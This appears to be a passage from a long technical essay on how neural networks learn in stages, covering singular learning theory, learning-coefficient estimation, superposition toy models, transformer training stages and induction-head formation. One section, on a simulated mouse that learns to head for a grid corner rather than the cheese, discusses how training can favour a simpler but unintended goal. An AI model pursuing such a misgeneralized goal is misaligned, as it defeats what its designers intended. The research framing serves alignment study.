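The low-hanging fruit prior has no formula for how hard a solution is to find. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, has a formula for how complex a solution is, which researchers can use to calculate how much data would justify moving to a more complex one. The theory is about Bayesian learning, whereas networks learn by gradient descent, but researchers have still drawn predictions about training from it and tested several of them in toy models.

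### The free-energy trade-off

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of a network's weights rather than choosing one setting. The initial probabilities are called the prior. After $n$ examples, the learner multiplies each probability by how likely those examples were under that setting, then rescales the results to get the posterior. If the loss $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, the multiplier is $e^{-nL}$.

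To see where the posterior concentrates, we can compare whole regions of weights, each surrounding one solution. A region does well if its best loss is low, but also if many of its weights are nearly as good as the best. After $n$ examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the best by $5/n$ has lost a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, so only settings within roughly $1/n$ of the best still count. Suppose the volume of settings within $\epsilon$ of the best loss shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$. The volume that still counts is then about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the region's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

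$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

The learner gives most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is higher for more complex solutions. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, a good fit matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate.

For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 20.

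| Examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 |
| 2,300 | 268.7 | 269.8 |
| 5,000 | 542.6 | 420.3 |

The more complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one at about 2,325 examples, where $n/\log n$ equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in losses, or $15/0.05=300$. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds go from nearly 80 to 1 in favour of the simple solution a hundred examples before the crossover to nearly 80 to 1 against it a hundred examples after. Marty and colleagues predicted a similar switch, using description length to measure complexity.

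Classical statistical models don't behave like this. Each setting of their weights computes a different function, every solution has a coefficient of half the number of weights, and the posterior narrows smoothly around a single answer. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, which makes the model "singular" and lets coefficients differ between solutions. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient has the lower free energy. *Patterning* (2026) relies on this when choosing training data to steer which solution a network learns.

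The formula leaves out smaller terms, including each region's prior probability. When $n$ is small, these terms can move a switch or remove it.

### Measuring the coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of $\lambda$ for a single trained network, based on the volume of low-loss weights around it. For two weights with the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the area with loss below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the coefficient is 1. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, it is $\tfrac14$, because the loss stays tiny near both axes. For the two-weight chain from earlier, it is $\tfrac12$. Once $ab$ equals its target, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ to match leaves the loss unchanged, so only one direction affects the loss. The coefficient is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated error is halved.

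Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The sampler starts at a checkpoint $w^*$, a saved copy of the weights, and takes many small steps. Each step combines three things: a gradient step on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate comes from how much the loss rises on average during this walk:

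$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\text{average loss nearby}-L(w^*)\Big).$$

With a million examples, $n/\log n$ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives a coefficient of about 72. The estimate is small if the loss stays low as the sampler disturbs the solution.

The coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training. If the sampler finds lower losses than the checkpoint's, the estimate can be negative. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint makes the estimates more stable, but the result then depends partly on how strong a pull the researcher chose.

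The sampler also lacks a proof that it works here. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, which deep linear networks break. Simple samplers can diverge on such landscapes. However, mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for deep linear networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could check five samplers against them in networks of up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate sampler adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Using small batches also removes the guarantee that the estimates are unbiased, but *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that small-batch estimates agreed with those of a slower standard sampler on a small ReLU network.

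*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports two further checks. For products of two low-rank matrices, the estimates followed the expected curve, but with coefficients 13 to 14% too small. For polynomials, whose learning coefficient should be about half their degree, the estimates were too low, especially when the inputs came from a narrow range. A likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss. If so, the estimator was measuring how many weights mattered at the precision of the experiment, which can be well below the theoretical value. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials become identical on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

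### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

The most exact test of the trade-off uses a network with 18 parameters. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, took a model that Anthropic had introduced to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network receives six numbers, compresses them into two and tries to restore the original six. In each input, only one of the six is nonzero. The output is

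$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where each of the six columns of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature, and $b$ is a list of six offsets.

Chen and colleagues proved that arranging the arrows as a regular polygon gives a point where the gradient is zero. The network represents five of the six features in the pentagon and all six in the hexagon.

| Solution | Coefficient | Loss |
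|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Each coefficient is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the independent ways they can vary without changing the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 parameters and gives a coefficient of 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow (two numbers) and its offset can also vary without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 parameters and gives a coefficient of 7.

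The free-energy formula, with a constant added for each region, predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700. This is a strong result because the formula is strictly valid only as $n$ goes to infinity and could easily have failed at a few hundred examples. Below 400 examples, they had trouble classifying the samples and advise against giving the match much weight.

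They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss moved from plateau to plateau, and at each one the network was near one of the known solutions. As the loss stepped down, the estimated coefficient stepped up, a pattern they call opposing staircases. They started many of these runs close to a four-sided solution to make sure that training would pass through several plateaus. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training from ordinary random weights would do the same.

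From this, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same jump at some number of examples. They judged that most of the jumps they saw had such a counterpart, and couldn't decide about two. But a jump that a Bayesian learner makes need not occur in training. They never saw training jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the theory had accurately predicted that switch in the posterior. A barrier of high loss between the two solutions may make the jump very unlikely at any given step.

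### Stages in two small transformers

The coefficients can't be computed exactly for transformers, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated them. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller model, with about 50,000, that learned in-context linear regression. Each input to the smaller model is a list of pairs $(x,y)$ produced by a hidden rule, $y=\mathbf t\cdot x$ plus noise, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The vector $\mathbf t$ changes with every list, so the model must infer it from the examples in that list, without any change to its weights.

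The researchers estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in each model that matched the stages.

| Model | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
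| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms the first part of a circuit for continuing repeated text |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Completes that circuit |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without looking at the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, as many weights in the last normalization layer fall to zero |
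| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a fifth stage in which the researchers found no important change. The method's advantage over the tests in earlier sections is that it can find boundaries even when no one knows what the model is learning. But the researchers found the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them, and with enough measurements some would probably match by chance. They also didn't intervene on the coefficient, so they couldn't tell whether changes in it cause the changes in the model.

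The coefficient fell in three of the stages in the table: the third stage of the language model and the last two of the regression model. Complexity only rises in saddle-to-saddle dynamics and in the typical Bayesian switch. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy. That explains why a network might end up at the simpler solution, but not why it went through the more complex one first. At least by the two main terms, a solution with equal loss and a lower coefficient has the lower free energy at every $n$. The researchers call these stages an open problem.

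### Solutions that appear and then vanish

In the regression task, every list had a new hidden vector. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues instead drew the vectors from a fixed set of $M$. A model then has two reasonable strategies: it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any hidden vector, or it can memorize the $M$ vectors and work out which one fits the examples. Memorizing always gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but as $M$ grows, the advantage shrinks and the model has more vectors to store.

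The trade-off therefore predicts three outcomes, depending on the number of vectors. With few vectors, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate, so the model should memorize from the start. With a moderate number, memorizing is more accurate but also more complex, so the model should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorizing later. With very many, the switch should come so late that training ends first. In the worked example above, halving the difference in loss and doubling the difference in coefficients would move the switch from about 2,300 examples to about 11,000.

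Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer of 2.65 million parameters with $M$ from 1 to 32,768, and with unlimited vectors. They measured the error on vectors outside the set to detect ridge regression. For $M$ between 16 and 128, this error fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the model specialized. Models trained on 362 or more vectors reached ridge regression and stayed there. Those trained on 182 or 256 ended between the two strategies.

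The estimated coefficients agreed with the explanation in one important respect. For fully trained models that had memorized their vectors, the coefficient increased with $M$ and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary solutions began to appear. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising above $M=32$, perhaps because those models had not fully memorized their vectors.

The models that never left ridge regression are harder to explain. For any finite $M$, a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to memorizing, because with enough data even a tiny improvement in loss outweighs the added complexity. The transformers may have been too small or trained too briefly, or gradient descent may follow a different rule. Carroll and colleagues couldn't determine which. I still find their study the most persuasive of the transformer studies, because the trade-off predicts which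 models should have a temporary solution.

### When a training example has most influence

If a network learns in stages, the effect of a training example should depend on the stage. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) derived this from the Bayesian picture in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measure the influence of one example on another by how the two losses vary together across weights drawn from the posterior. If weights that do better on the first example also tend to do better on the second, counting the first more heavily in training should help with the second.

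During a switch, the posterior is split between two solutions, with a share $\pi$ on one of them. This adds a term to the covariance of the two losses:

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in each example's loss between the two solutions. If the differences are 2 and 1, the term is 0.5 when the posterior is evenly split and only 0.02 when 99% of it is on one side. Influence should therefore peak at the switch, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. It can also change sign, if the switch helps with one example and hurts another.

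Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network, like the one Saxe and colleagues had analysed, that learned the properties of living things. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, learning from the dog example helped it learn the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, learning from the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. The peaks came when the network began to learn a new distinction.

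When the researchers retrained the network without the dog, the losses on the other items changed over time in a similar pattern. In other runs, they removed examples only briefly, which had the largest effect when it coincided with the predicted peak. This is good evidence that the measure detects a causal effect and its timing. In language models, the influence of tokens such as delimiters, or tokens in repeated patterns, also changed suddenly around known transitions.

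The experiment is less useful as a test of the Bayesian theory itself, because another account also predicts the result. For the linear network, Lee and colleagues could derive the same rise and fall from how strongly the network had learned each component, without assuming that the posterior was split between two solutions.

### Agents that head for the corner

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of right answers. Regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible, replaces the loss. They proved a version of the free-energy formula for an idealized Bayesian learner, under a condition that holds, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal strategy.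 From this they predicted that the regret of an agent trained by gradient descent would go through plateaus, and that the coefficient would jump whenever the regret dropped.

Their test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. A convolutional network controlled the mouse and usually went through three phases during training. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

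Over 25 training runs, the average coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. These differences were large compared with the standard deviations across runs, which were 6, 47 and 85. The researchers had chosen settings for which most runs went through all three phases. With some other settings, the mouse went straight from the first phase to the third.

The regret dropped and the coefficient jumped together, as predicted. But in every run the coefficient fell gradually during the third phase, while the mouse's behaviour barely changed. As in the regression model, the network seems to have moved to a simpler way of producing nearly the same behaviour.

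Elliott and colleagues connect the middle phase to AI alignment. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have pursued the corner, though its designer probably wanted it to pursue the cheese. By the formula, a Bayesian learner prefers such a strategy if it is simpler than the intended one by more than $n/\log n$ times the difference in regret. A strategy that is wrong only in rare situations has little extra regret, so the learner could prefer it for a long time. The argument applies to real agents only if gradient descent trades regret against complexity in a similar way.

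### Whether training resembles Bayesian inference

Parity is the clearest case where gradient descent doesn't find the solution with the lower free energy. A ReLU network with 10,000 weights is large enough to compute the parity of 50 secret bits out of 100, and no solution in it can have a learning coefficient above 5,000. With half the squared error as the loss, a network that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.5, and one that computes the parity has a loss of zero. Ignoring the smaller terms, the parity solution would have the lower free energy after at most about 120,000 examples. As shown earlier, gradient descent would need around $10^{30}$ examples to reliably move even one weight in the right direction.

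Vaintrob and Panickssery's objection to the Solomonoff prior also applies here. A solution's high posterior probability doesn't help training find it if no downhill path leads there. Using the sampler that estimates the coefficient wouldn't solve this problem, because it also follows gradients.

The Bayesian theory also differs from network training in what $n$ means. In the theory, a switch happens because the learner has seen more examples, but a network often trains on the same dataset many times, so the number of examples stays fixed while the network changes. Elliott and colleagues handle this by counting every trajectory used in training so far, but they acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the posterior relates to the results of gradient descent. The size of the starting weights also affects how long plateaus last, and the free-energy formula has no term for it unless the prior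 serves as one.

Defenders of the theory reply that training and Bayesian inference may agree locally. Gradient descent with noisy batches resembles the sampler used to estimate the coefficient, which also combines gradient steps with noise. Within one region, where no barrier or missing path blocks training, training and inference could plausibly favour the same kinds of weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes this approach by treating the surroundings of each checkpoint as a separate Bayesian model. On this view, parity is no objection, because the parity solution is far from the weights where training starts.

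An experiment by Lau and colleagues fits this reply fairly well. They trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most of the networks reached a training loss close to zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower coefficients and better test accuracy. The ordinary Bayesian account doesn't predict this difference, because a posterior computed from the data has no learning rate. But all three changes tend to make training noisier, and noise acts like a higher temperature in a sampler, making small differences in loss matter less and the volume of a region matter more. That would favour solutions with low coefficients.

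The reply also makes the theory less ambitious, because if the agreement is only local, the coefficient describes how complex the current solution is but doesn't predict which distant solution the network will reach next, or when. In a linear network, even the local version is uncertain, because every plateau before the last is near a saddle point, where the coefficient isn't strictly defined. The opposing staircases in the superposition model and the mouse experiment support a rough link between the two kinds of learning. However, the missing jump to the hexagon and the transformers that never moved away from ridge regression suggest that the link fails when the next solution is far from the current one.

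### Grokking as a further test

In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss, and the dataset stays the same, so the usual trade between fit and complexity can't explain why generalization comes so late. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore uses the learning coefficient to explain which solution is statistically preferable, and leaves the question of when the network moves from one to the other to the dynamics of training.

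The researchers trained networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, with 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds. The average coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed. They estimated the coefficient from the training data alone, so it signaled generalization without any new sums. After the network had generalized, the coefficient kept falling while an ordinary measure of the loss's curvature began to rise, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

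The paper also derives formulas for the coefficients, but these don't establish that the generalizing solution is simpler. For this network, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the first assumes a frozen hidden layer. The second would also be lower if many of the trained neurons are redundant. For now, the evidence that complexity falls comes from the measured curve.

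Lakkapragada hypothesized that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The idea came from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their times to grok varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the superposition model, even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so that test was inconclusive.

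An analogy with chemistry may explain the weak fit. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between its starting and final states, so two reactions that release the same energy can run at very different speeds. Similarly, we can't work out the height of the barrier between the memorizing and generalizing solutions from their free energies alone. Lakkapragada leaves finding a way to estimate it to future work.

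## Attention patterns that form in sequence

During two of its training stages, Hoogland and colleagues' language model formed a circuit of attention heads that continues repeated text. Several groups have trained small transformers on artificial sequences to find out how this circuit forms. Researchers design these sequences themselves, so they can work out the best possible predictor at each level of structure. One predictor uses only how common each token is (a token is the unit a model reads, such as a word or a character), a better one also uses the previous token, and so on. At any point in training, the researchers can check which predictor the network matches.

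### Induction heads

An attention head moves information between positions in a sequence. It computes a query vector $q_t$ for the current position $t$, and a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector for every position $s$ up to that point. The current position then receives a weighted average of the values, with weights

$$a_{ts}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_r}}.$$

This formula is the softmax. When all the scores $q_t\cdot k_s$ are zero, the head averages evenly over all positions so far. When one score is far above the rest, the head copies from that position.

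An induction head completes a pattern that has already occurred. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also contains information about "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and copies it to the output.

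Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appeared suddenly. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, at which point the right token was roughly 1.5 times as probable late in the text as early on. Nearly all of the increase came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the induction heads formed and the loss curve showed a bump. The models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

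One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a key could mix the current token with the previous one, even one-layer models improved, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues noted that the models might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, and that induction heads might be only one result.

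### Forming from the output down

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed data that require both general knowledge and information from the context. They generated random sequences using the frequencies with which characters follow one another in a small Shakespeare text, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but the researchers drew that character anew for each sequence. If "s" always follows "t" in one sequence, the network can learn this only from an earlier "ts" in the same sequence. When the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted the character after a trigger's second and later occurrences with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

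The researchers then simplified the transformer so that each weight matrix had one job. They treated each matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors as a sum:

$$W=\sum_{(i,j)}v_j\,u_i^{\top}.$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In 128 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by only about 0.09. Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ therefore returns roughly the vector stored with $u_i$, plus a little noise. Bietti and colleagues checked what fraction of the intended pairs a matrix returned, so they could tell when it had learned them without relying on the loss.

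When all the matrices trained together, the network learned the general character-pair frequencies quickly and the induction head more slowly. To find the order in which the parts of the induction head form, the researchers scored predictions only for the tokens that follow triggers and froze some matrices for the first 300 updates. Training the attention weights had no effect while the output matrix, which turns the attended token into a prediction, was frozen. The output matrix, however, learned its token pairs even when attention was still almost uniform. Attention was also easier to learn in the later layer first than in the earlier layer first.

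The order makes sense given how much each matrix can lower the loss at the start. An untrained head averages over the whole sequence. When a trigger occurs for the second time, that average always includes the character that followed it the first time, while other characters appear only as often as usual. So the gradient pushes the output matrix to make characters from the context more likely. Once it does, attending to the right position lowers the loss, which gives the later layer a gradient, and the earlier layer follows. Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, are enough in an idealized version.

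*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar delay when all the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$. The weights outside the attention calculation line up along one direction in a time of about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the key and query weights stay close to their initial size. When the weights are near zero, changing where the model attends has almost no effect on the output, so the key and query weights have almost no gradient.

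The induction head is a borderline case of stepwise learning. Unlike a single bit of a parity, the output matrix slightly improves the predictions on its own, but too little to produce a separate drop in the loss.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Watching the parts form can't establish which of them delays the others. To test this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping, which replaces parts of the computation with a finished version from the first update onward, so that the network has to learn only the rest.

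A transformer received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes, which it had to label. There were five possible labels, reassigned at random for each sequence. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

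The plateau resembles the one in a chain of three weights. If two of the weights are already at their final values, the third approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues therefore used a network with only one head in its second layer and kept clamping until the remaining curve looked exponential.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a change over about 200,000 updates |
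| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same curve |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper change, over about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a change over about 50,000 updates |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Exponential |

Matching here means finding the earlier position that fits the current image, and copying means outputting the label at that position. Researchers had expected the first layer and matching to matter, but had usually assumed copying was easy.

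Which part causes the delay depends on the data. Increasing the number of image classes slowed matching but not copying, and increasing the number of labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so the researchers couldn't have told the two changes apart using the loss curve alone. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between curves, although the network was small and the researchers judged the curves by their shape.

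The experiment also makes effective units harder to count. With eight heads in the second layer, several became induction heads. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, but accuracy was still about 98% without it, because the others together could replace it. Each head could also learn the task as the only one in its layer, but more slowly, so the extra heads sped up training but weren't necessary for the final solution.

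### From single-token counts to pair counts

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) generates each sequence from a new random Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. These probabilities differ between sequences, so a network has to estimate them from the context.

Suppose the context is ABABABA. Counting single tokens makes A slightly more likely to come next, since it accounts for four tokens out of seven. Counting pairs points to B, which has followed A all three times. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for B is

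$$\frac{c+1}{N+k}=\frac{3+1}{3+2}=0.8,$$

where $c$ is how often B has followed A, $N$ is how often anything has followed A, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens.

The researchers compared a two-layer transformer's predictions with those of each strategy, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The transformer began with uniform guesses, then came close to single-token counting and stayed there for a long plateau. When the loss next dropped, its predictions moved from single-token counting towards pair counting. When the next token depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with counts of triples.

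Learning to count single tokens seems to delay learning to count pairs, rather than prepare the model for it. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where single-token counts carried no information, then tested them on the original chains. These transformers learned pair counting much faster, without the long plateau. This suggests that an easy partial solution can slow down the learning of a better one.

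A minimal model suggests how attention patterns form in sequence. It has a list of weights that sets how far back the first layer attends, and a matrix that sets which tokens the second layer treats as matches. To count pairs, the first layer must attend one token back and the second must match each token only with itself. If the first layer instead attends to the current token and the second treats all tokens as equally good matches, the model counts single tokens.

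With uniform starting weights, the first gradient step pushes the matrix in the right direction, about four times as strongly for matches between identical tokens as for others. But the same step mostly raises the first layer's weight on the current token, because single-token counts are immediately useful. The first layer gets a clear push towards attending to the previous token only after the matrix has begun to change. When single-token counts carry no information, the first layer gets no strong initial push towards the current token.

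Removing the single-token signal can also strengthen the pair signal, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. In a chain of two tokens, for example, giving both the same random chance of repeating makes them equally common, but it also doubles the average squared correlation between neighbouring tokens, from $1/6$ to $1/3$. A similar effect may account for some of the speed-up.

The minimal model also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour looking back any odd number of tokens, although only looking back one token is useful. A rough calculation for a vocabulary of two tokens shows why. If neighbouring tokens have correlation $\lambda$, looking back $\ell$ tokens for a match helps in proportion to about $\lambda^{\ell+1}$. Over random chains, $\lambda$ is as often negative as positive, so its odd powers average to zero. The average of $\lambda^{\ell+1}$ is therefore $1/6$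 for one token back, zero for two and $1/15$ for three. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop. Few other accounts would predict this pattern, so it is much stronger evidence for the minimal model than the plateaus are.

### Why the loss pauses at simpler predictors

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training slows down at these solutions. A $k$-gram predictor finds earlier places where the previous $k-1$ tokens matched the current ones, and counts which token came next. Single-token counting is the case $k=1$, and pair counting is $k=2$. The paper proves that the gradient is close to zero at weights that implement a shorter $k$-gram predictor, even when the data require a longer context.

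For a weight $\theta_i$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb E\big[\langle p_\theta-p,\;\partial_{\theta_i}\log p_\theta\rangle\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $p$ is the true distribution of the next token. Suppose that C follows A 90% of the time if the token before A was X, and 10% of the time if it was Y, with X and Y equally common there. A pair predictor gives C a probability of 50% in both cases, which is 0.4 too low after X and 0.4 too high after Y. The network could do better by treating the cases differently. But the heads that would read X or Y are switched off, so a small change to any weight shifts both predictions equally, and the two errors cancel in the average.

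The gradient is zero only when sequences are infinitely long and attention weights are infinitely large, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. The condition on the weights is mild because the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow. Sequence length is a more serious limitation, since counts from short sequences are noisy and nobody knows exactly which estimator a transformer learns from them.

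One experiment used sequences of 32 tokens, where each token depended on the previous two, and a network with two heads in its first layer. At first both heads spread their attention evenly. During the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then one head shifted its attention to the token before that, and the loss dropped. The theory allows for two heads attending to the same token, because a predictor stays the same when both copy that token. This duplication resembles the saddles that Zhang, Saxe and Latham constructed by copying a neuron.

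The theorem doesn't explain why the previous token came first. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a predictor that reads only the token two places back is also near-stationary. With the random probabilities they use, that token is no less important than the previous one. The result identifies points where training can pause, but a theory of the order in which patterns form also has to predict which of these points training reaches and how it leaves them.

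### Heads that compete and then specialize

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* makes the order testable by giving some positions more influence than others. In its main experiment, the next token depends on the last 12, which form three groups of four:

$$x_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3}A_k\cdot\tfrac14\sum_{i\in I(k)}x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Here $I(k)$ is the set of positions in group $k$, and each token is a vector with a single 1. The rule averages the tokens in each group, multiplies the average by that group's matrix $A_k$, and adds the results to get scores for the next token. The matrices are the same for every sequence. They differ in strength by a constant factor $m$, with the most recent group's matrix the strongest, so $m=1.5$ gives strengths in the ratio 2.25 to 1.5 to 1. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by using one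 head for each group.

By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group while the other two still attended to the strongest, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The researchers call the first period competitive and the later one cooperative.

They also measured the transformer's KL divergence from three ideal predictors, which used the strongest group, the two strongest groups and all three groups. The divergence from the one-group predictor dipped, then rose as the transformer began to use more groups. The divergence from the two-group predictor did the same later, and the divergence from the three-group predictor fell and stayed low. They found the same pattern when they compared the transformer with transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. At each dip, the full transformer's predictions nearly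 matched those of a network that had learned to use the corresponding amount of context, so it seems to learn where to look and how to use what it finds there at the same time.

In a simplified regression version of the task, heads that start out identical stay identical, so all three attend to the strongest group and each supplies a third of its contribution. Heads that start a small distance $\epsilon$ apart are guaranteed to stay close for a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. When one eventually stops attending to that group, the other two each have to increase their share from a third to a half.

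The departing head starts to learn the second group's matrix while still attending mostly to the first group, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The remaining heads cancel this term by learning its negative, until the departing head's attention has moved. A theory of plateaus alone would not predict this cancellation. The cancellation also appeared in a simplified transformer trained on the original task, although the match was only qualitative.

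The proofs assume independent inputs, mutually orthogonal matrices, and distinct strengths. The proof that the departing head learns the second group also assumes that the head already leans towards that group. The theory therefore covers what happens after a head starts to leave more fully than how it starts to leave.

Changing the set-up helps to separate the causes:

- Smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. With initial attention weights of exactly zero, the heads stayed identical, and the transformer learned only one pattern.
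- With equal strengths ($m=1$), it learned one pattern first, by chance, and the other two together. With $m=1.3$ there were three overlapping stages, and with $m=1.5$ they were distinct.
- Reversing the order of importance still produced competition followed by specialization, so the effect doesn't depend on recent tokens being the most informative.

With less training data, the transformer went through fewer stages before its error on new data stopped falling. At that point, it used only the strongest groups. With 600 training sequences, it gave little attention to the weakest group even after it had begun to fit noise. The free-energy trade-off also predicts that a learner with less data will settle on a simpler solution, but here the simpler solution is an earlier point on the training path.

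### Rank, heads and the optimizer

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer learns in stages when its attention matrices are diagonal and only those matrices are trained. The output then depends on the weights only through products of pairs, so each pair behaves like a two-weight chain. If the weights start at size $\alpha$, each stage lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$. At most one new product grows to a noticeable size in each stage, which raises the rank of one head's attention weights by at most one.

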